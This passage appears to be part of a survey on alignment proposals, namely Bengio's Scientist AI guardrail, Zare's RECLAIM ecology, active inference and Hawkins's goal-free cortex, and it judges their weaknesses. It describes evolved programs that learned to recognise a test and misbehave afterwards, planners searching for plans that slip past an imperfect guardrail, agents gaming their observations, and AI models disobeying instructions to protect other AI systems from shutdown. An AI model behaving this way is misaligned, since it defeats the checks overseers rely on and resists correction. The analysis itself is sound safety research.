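Intuitively, serious harm takes many coordinated errors, and training never rewards the coordination. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm, it might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

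They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1 per cent of predictors had that belief, the share of dangerous ones would be close to 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic mistake like this would clash with other things the predictor has learned, and that training would penalise it. This is a good answer for flattery, which people have written about for centuries, but a weaker one for new kinds of harm that barely appear in the data.

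C_bad is harder still to judge. Untrained networks that happen to predict as well as trained ones are so rare that nobody can collect a sample and count the dangerous ones. Training might raise the dangerous share a great deal if something that helps with prediction also tends to produce goals. For instance, predicting what people will do requires a model of planning, and a network might use that model to make plans of its own. Consequence-invariance removes the direct reason to expect a large C_bad, but it provides little evidence about indirect reasons like this one.

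Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would still have to give wrong answers about harm repeatedly, which would raise its loss. The size of the increase depends on how often training includes questions about harm. A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, Q approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as a guardrail based on the posterior itself. But this result holds only in the limit, which no real training run reaches.

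### What the theorem does not cover

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the theorem as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list a good deal that it does not establish:

- It does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, or who attack it with adversarial questions.
- It does not cover isolated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power.
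- It does not show that the posterior recognises every hazard. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a hazard missing from the data doesn't count.
- It does not cover a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged.
- It does not cover agents built on top of a predictor, or several predictors that interact.
- It does not ensure that the network's answers reveal everything it has learned, since some of this may have no expression in words.

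They also point out that many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. If the guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of harm by 1 per cent and the effects compound, a thousand answers multiply the odds by about 21,000. A real deployment would need a limit on the total risk as well as on each answer.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is building the system step by step and testing each component. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan was to train small models of fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, and to fine-tune existing language models on the rewritten data. The aim is to show that honesty improves without a loss of capability. Researchers could also measure how goal-directed such a predictor is, as others have done with a language model on small grids.

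The 2026 paper suggests trying to refute its central claim, that dangerous predictors are rare, by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them. For now, the case for the Scientist AI is entirely theoretical, whereas the evidence on reward hacking comes from systems that people use every day.

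### Do human drives get in anyway?

Bengio believes that language models acquire some of their unintended goals by imitating human text. He gives the example of models that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. Reward-seeking doesn't easily explain this behaviour, but people might do the same for others like themselves. A Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, so it might acquire the same goals.

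The reply is that the predictor learns to explain a plea for survival, not to write one. Training does reward something different, but the predictor still has to learn how people plead. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could recover an ordinary language model's next-word predictions by asking the predictor how likely each continuation is. A short program could therefore turn the predictor back into an imitator of people. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public users to factual questions and bar questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do next.

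Keeping the drives out also requires training from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be much cheaper, but Bengio accepts that the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply. Nobody can settle how capable a full-size Scientist AI would be without building one. Bengio expects it to cost about as much as an ordinary model and perhaps to reason better. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, think it will probably be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong reason not to use it.

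Dung and Mai are more favourable about safety. They assess seven alignment methods against seven general ways such methods can fail. They judge that the Scientist AI avoids four of these, including systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, while reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids two. But they suspect that agency may emerge in any sufficiently capable system. They also warn that a superintelligent chatbot without goals could still manipulate people, since its answers affect whoever reads them. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for manipulation, but it can't prevent an accurate answer from having bad effects, so the guardrail has to do that.

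### When the software supplies the goal

As with Karnofsky's tool, a short program can turn the predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a user's goal, and carries out the one with the highest probability. Bengio intends to build agents in roughly this way, but with the predictor also estimating the probability of harm. In Lu and Bengio's version, people set the goal, the unacceptable harms and the risk thresholds. The program might then propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness.

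The goal is then written in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. This is a clear improvement over a trained agent whose goal is hidden in the network's weights, but a visible goal can still be wrong. If the hospital with the long waiting list used such a system, an honest predictor would correctly give the weekend form a very high probability of shortening the list.

A wide search finds errors in a guardrail, just as it does in a proxy. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, a program that examines a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that pass. Bengio accepts that no imperfect guardrail can withstand a planner trained to defeat it. He would train the planner and the guardrail as one network, reject plans whose risk the guardrail can't estimate reliably, and avoid optimising the planner hard around such plans. Like a quantilizer, this limits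 optimisation where the score is least trustworthy. It works only if the network can detect when its own estimates are unreliable. Bengio says similar mathematics will yield guarantees for agents, but the 2026 theorem does not include such guarantees.

### What people still have to specify

Somebody has to choose the prior, and the choice matters most where there is least evidence. Suppose a new compound might be poisonous in a way that no existing data reveal. The guardrail may withhold the recipe if the prior gives this a probability of 1 per cent, but will release it if the prior gives it one in a million. Russell's machine also needs a prior, but one about what people want. A prior about how the world works is probably easier to get roughly right, because people can test its predictions.

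The designers must also define harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect definition is enough, because only the guardrail uses it and training never optimises for it. They write the definition in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each possible meaning. An answer might carry a 0.1 per cent risk on one reading of "serious harm" and a 40 per cent risk on another. If the predictor assigns the second reading a probability of 25 per cent, the overall risk is about 10 per cent, and the guardrail would probably withhold the answer.

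This caution doesn't extend to harms that no reading of the definition covers. Leaving out such a harm is less dangerous than leaving medicine out of the three-good example, because the predictor isn't maximising anything that would use up the medicine, though a planner built on top of it might be.

Bengio says society should set the threshold according to the kind of harm. Measuring risk in log-odds complicates this. An answer that raises a risk from 1 to 2 per cent counts about the same as one that raises it from one in a billion to two in a billion, although the first adds ten million times as much risk. Designers can have the guardrail ignore changes below some minimum probability, but they then have to choose that minimum.

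The last choice is which question to ask. In the second bank example, a regulator who asks for a forecast that will remain accurate after publication gets 20 per cent, while one who asks which published figure would make a run least likely gets 0 per cent. Both answers are truthful, but a regulator who acts on the second will publish a false forecast.

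## Designs with no reward function: evolution, active inference and brain models

The Scientist AI still learns by minimising an objective that people wrote. Three other proposals are presented as needing no external reward. One evolves small programs in a simulated ecology, one gives an agent expectations about what it will observe, and one copies the part of the brain that models the world but not the parts that supply its drives. Each raises the same three questions. Does some criterion still determine which behaviour persists? Can a system satisfy that criterion in unwanted ways? What makes the system do what people want?

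### An ecology that runs on prediction

In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) blames reward hacking on training towards proxies, and points out that biological evolution produced intelligence without proxies. Zare's alternative, RECLAIM, is a world of small programs that survive by predicting data.

Each program, or unit, is a network that starts with 5 to 50 nodes and occupies one cell of a grid. Number sequences, text, waves and random noise flow across the grid. At every step, a unit reads the data near it, compares them with its last prediction and makes a new one. Its energy E then changes:

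E(next step) = E(now) + αCV − βK − γ

V is the amount of data the unit processes, K is the computation it uses, and γ is the cost of staying alive for one step. The researcher chooses α, β and γ. C measures how economically the unit predicts:

C = (size of input / number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

A unit disappears when its energy reaches zero. Once it has about twice its starting energy, it can split, giving half its energy to a mutated copy in an empty neighbouring cell. During its life, a unit also strengthens connections that were active when it gained energy. Units can gain energy by predicting each other's signals as well as the raw data. Zare expects this to produce a food chain with more abstract processing at each level.

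Zare argues that this removes the gap between proxy and intention. A reward model is a proxy for human satisfaction, whereas the energy equation is the physics of the units' world and isn't a proxy for anything, so the units can't hack it. Zare concedes that the equation is a selection criterion, but says it selects without reference to a purpose, as gravity does. On this view, Goodhart's law applies only to criteria based on a human standard, such as a teacher's when marking an exam.

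This is unconvincing because Zare hopes the ecology will produce specialisation, analogy and curiosity. The energy equation is therefore a proxy for intelligence, and units may score well on it without becoming intelligent. Zare also calls the ratio of input size to active nodes an "efficiently computable proxy" for true compression.

Zare lists several ways in which units might game the equation, such as memorising a short repeating pattern or shrinking to a single node. To prevent the second, the cost of staying alive must exceed what a one-node unit could earn by crude guessing. This turns out to be a very demanding condition. Suppose the input is 20 numbers, scaled so that always guessing the average gives a prediction error of 1, and α and V are both 1:

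| Unit | Active nodes | Energy gained per step, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses the average | 1 | 7.4 |
| Predicts perfectly | 2 | 10 |
| Predicts perfectly | 3 | 6.7 |
| Predicts perfectly | 10 | 2 |

A living cost above 7.4 starves the guesser, but also every unit with three or more active nodes, however well that unit predicts. The ecology would then favour tiny networks, although Zare predicts that networks will grow. Weighting errors ten times as heavily would solve this, because the guesser would then gain only about 0.001. But the researcher would be changing a formula because it favoured the wrong thing, as designers do when they repair a reward function.

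Nobody has yet tested Zare's predictions. The paper is a theoretical proposal, with the experiments still to come.

### What evolved programs do to their selection criterion

The comparison with a river is easier to check, because researchers have been evolving programs for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the experimenters.

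Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a ten-second life, hoping for limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Sims had to let the creatures topple before he started measuring.

Zare could reply that Sims wrote a fitness function, which RECLAIM leaves out, but some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited the simulated physics. They twitched small body parts very fast, which built up errors in the simulator's arithmetic, and the energy these errors created shot them through the water. Simulated physics is a program and often has bugs like this, unlike the terrain a river flows over.

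In the second case, organisms competed to copy themselves, with no target behaviour. Charles Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system moved each mutant to a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating.

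Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each family line and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

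These organisms were short programs that could not have planned this or intended to deceive. Selection still produced behaviour resembling Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system passes the test and misbehaves later.

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a closer precedent for RECLAIM. PolyWorld's organisms have small neural networks, spend energy on everything they do, and regain it by eating. Yaeger uses a fitness function to get a population started, but survival is the only criterion once the organisms can sustain their numbers.

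Early populations often became what Yaeger called "indolent cannibals", which stayed in one place, mated, killed each other and ate the dead. *Polyworld Movies* explains that each newborn came with energy that was not taken from its parents, so children were an excellent source of food. Once Yaeger deducted that energy from the parents, the colonies became rare. Such colonies also formed even when the dead left nothing to eat, so food was not their only advantage, and having mates close by turned out to matter more.

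RECLAIM seems to contain a similar source of unearned energy, because a unit that predicts its neighbour's signal gains energy while the neighbour loses none. Two related units could therefore each emit a constant signal and survive by predicting the other's with a single active node. A cap on how much data each location supplies might limit the gain, but the energy equation does not rule out this strategy.

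### A process without goals can produce goals

Natural selection has no goal. It does not represent the future or choose anything for its consequences, yet it produced animals that stalk prey, store food and plan. PolyWorld shows a modest version of this: in the most advanced run Yaeger describes, organisms sought out food and circled it while eating, although nothing in the program attracted them to it. A selection process without goals can therefore produce things that have them. Zare accepts that complex units might develop their own goals, and treats this as an open question.

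RECLAIM also selects directly for behaviour that Bostrom expected only as a means to other goals. A lineage lasts only if its units stay alive, gather energy and copy themselves, so selection favours all three from the start. These behaviours are harmless in a ten-node network on a simulated grid, and they might not carry over to the real world. But selecting for survival is a questionable starting point for a machine that people want to be able to switch off.

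The proposal offers very little to make the ecology do what people want. Zare says that the researcher controls the environment and not the behaviour, that RECLAIM does not guarantee safety, and that people may struggle to communicate with a system whose representations need not match human concepts. Zare hopes to design the environment so that harmful behaviour uses more energy than it gains. But somebody must then decide what counts as harmful and build that into the physics, which brings back the specification problem.

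Evolution can produce useful things. Horse breeders get faster horses, for example, but they do it by adding their own criterion for which horses mate.

### Active inference: preferences written as expectations

Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by keeping their observations unsurprising. An active inference agent has a model of how the world produces its observations. It adjusts its beliefs to reduce variational free energy, which is an upper limit on how surprising an observation is under the model. To decide what to do, it calculates an expected free energy G for each possible policy π, and chooses the policy with the lowest:

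G(π) = D(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)) + ambiguity

Q(o | π) is what the agent predicts it will observe if it follows the policy. P(o) is a distribution over observations that the agent starts with. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) calls this term risk. Ambiguity is how poorly the observations would reveal the true state of the world. The same quantity can take another form:

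G(π) = −(expected value of ln P(o)) − (expected information gain)

This shows that the agent pursues information as well as observations to which P gives a high probability. Researchers use several versions of the formula, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) finds no agreed definition from which the others follow.

Neither formula contains a reward, but P(o) serves the same purpose. It is formally a belief about what the agent will observe, but it functions as a preference because the agent acts to make it come true. *Scaling active inference* (2019) describes it as encoding the agent's goals and desires, and *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) calls it "the key component that defines the behaviour of the agent".

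Suppose a grower wants a greenhouse kept warm and gives its controller a P(o) of 95 per cent for a warm thermometer reading and 5 per cent for a cold one. Suppose also that the readings leave no ambiguity:

| Policy | Chance of a warm reading | G |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the greenhouse constantly | 100% | 0.05 |
| Let it get cold one time in twenty | 95% | 0 |
| Leave the heating off | 20% | 1.91 |
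| Leave the heating off and shine a lamp on the thermometer | 100% | 0.05 |

The lamp scores as well as constant heating, but the plants freeze. A reward-maximising agent has the same problem when a camera reads its reward. Preferences over observations don't specify how those observations come about. Designers can instead specify preferences over the model's internal states, but this only works if the right state in the model corresponds to the right outcome.

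The best policy in the table lets the greenhouse get cold one time in twenty, because the agent tries to match a distribution instead of maximising a score. *Active inference* (2019) points out this difference. Matching could be an advantage, since an agent that has matched its target has no reason to push further. But the designer must get the probabilities right as well as the outcomes, and a grower who wrote 95 per cent probably did not want the greenhouse to be cold the rest of the time.

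The same paper accepts that a reward function can be read as the logarithm of P(o), and vice versa. For example, if one observation earns 5 points more than another, the corresponding P makes it about 148 (e⁵) times as likely. Any mistake in the reward therefore carries over into the preferences that P encodes.

Leaving out the preferences doesn't produce a helpful agent either. In the version used in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference*, having no preference about something amounts to "liking whatever we predict will happen". The agent would still seek clear observations but would have no reason to keep the plants alive.

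Somebody therefore has to supply the preferences, which is difficult for rich observations such as video. According to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), some researchers have reused the reward functions of existing reinforcement-learning tasks. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) instead learned the preferences from expert behaviour, and their experiments suggest this can work. They present their method as a new way to infer rewards from behaviour, so it inherits the problem that the same behaviour can fit many different preferences. This work shows that active inference agents can learn and act, but it does not test whether they exploit bad preferences any less than other agents exploit bad rewards.

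### A map without a traveller

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins (2021) argues in *A Thousand Brains* that intelligence needs no goals. In his view, we are intelligent because the neocortex, the large folded sheet on the outside of the human brain, learns a model of the world. Hunger, fear and ambition come from older parts of the brain. The neocortex is like a map, which shows how to reach a village but provides no reason to go there. A machine built on the same principles would have no drives unless its designers added some.

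Neuroscientists dispute such a clean division between old and new brain, but the argument depends only on the claim that a system can model the world without having goals. That claim is plausible, and LawZero hopes to build something close to such a system.

The learner still keeps the parts of its model that predict well and revises the rest. If it also controls where it looks, it could predict well by staring at a blank wall. To prevent this, designers would have to give it some reason to look at more interesting things, which is already a small drive.

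A map on its own also provides no reason to prefer one action to another, as Russell said of machines without objectives. Hawkins agrees that robots need motivation to be useful, since construction robots sent to Mars might otherwise sit idle. But if the designers rewarded the robots for every shelter they finished, the robots might build hundreds of shelters that leak. The cortex-like model would make them better builders, but they would not learn from it that the designers wanted shelters people could live in, or at least would have no reason to act on that knowledge.

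Hawkins thinks a runaway goal is unlikely for two reasons. A machine would have to obey its first request and ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason to design one that way. It would also need enough resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. The second reason is strong, especially for machines with little access to the outside world. But in the first, Hawkins overlooks the coffee-fetching robot, which has a reason to resist later instructions even though nobody designed it to.

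He also expects designers to build in safeguards, like a car that brakes for an obstacle even when the driver's foot is on the accelerator. This works well in a car because a car doesn't plan, but a robot that plans might look for a way around a safeguard that keeps it from reaching the next shelter.

Hawkins has a framework for how the neocortex learns but no finished algorithm, so nobody has been able to build a highly capable machine of this kind and check whether it stays free of drives. If it did, people could use it without giving it drives, by asking it questions and acting on the answers themselves. This would avoid a wrong goal inside the machine, but it would be safe only as far as the people asking could recognise a bad plan, as with the hospital planner's forms.

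His view is much less favourable to RECLAIM, which tries to obtain intelligence by first building things that replicate. He writes that anything capable of self-replication is a potential existential threat, but "Intelligence, on its own, is not" (quoted in Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*).
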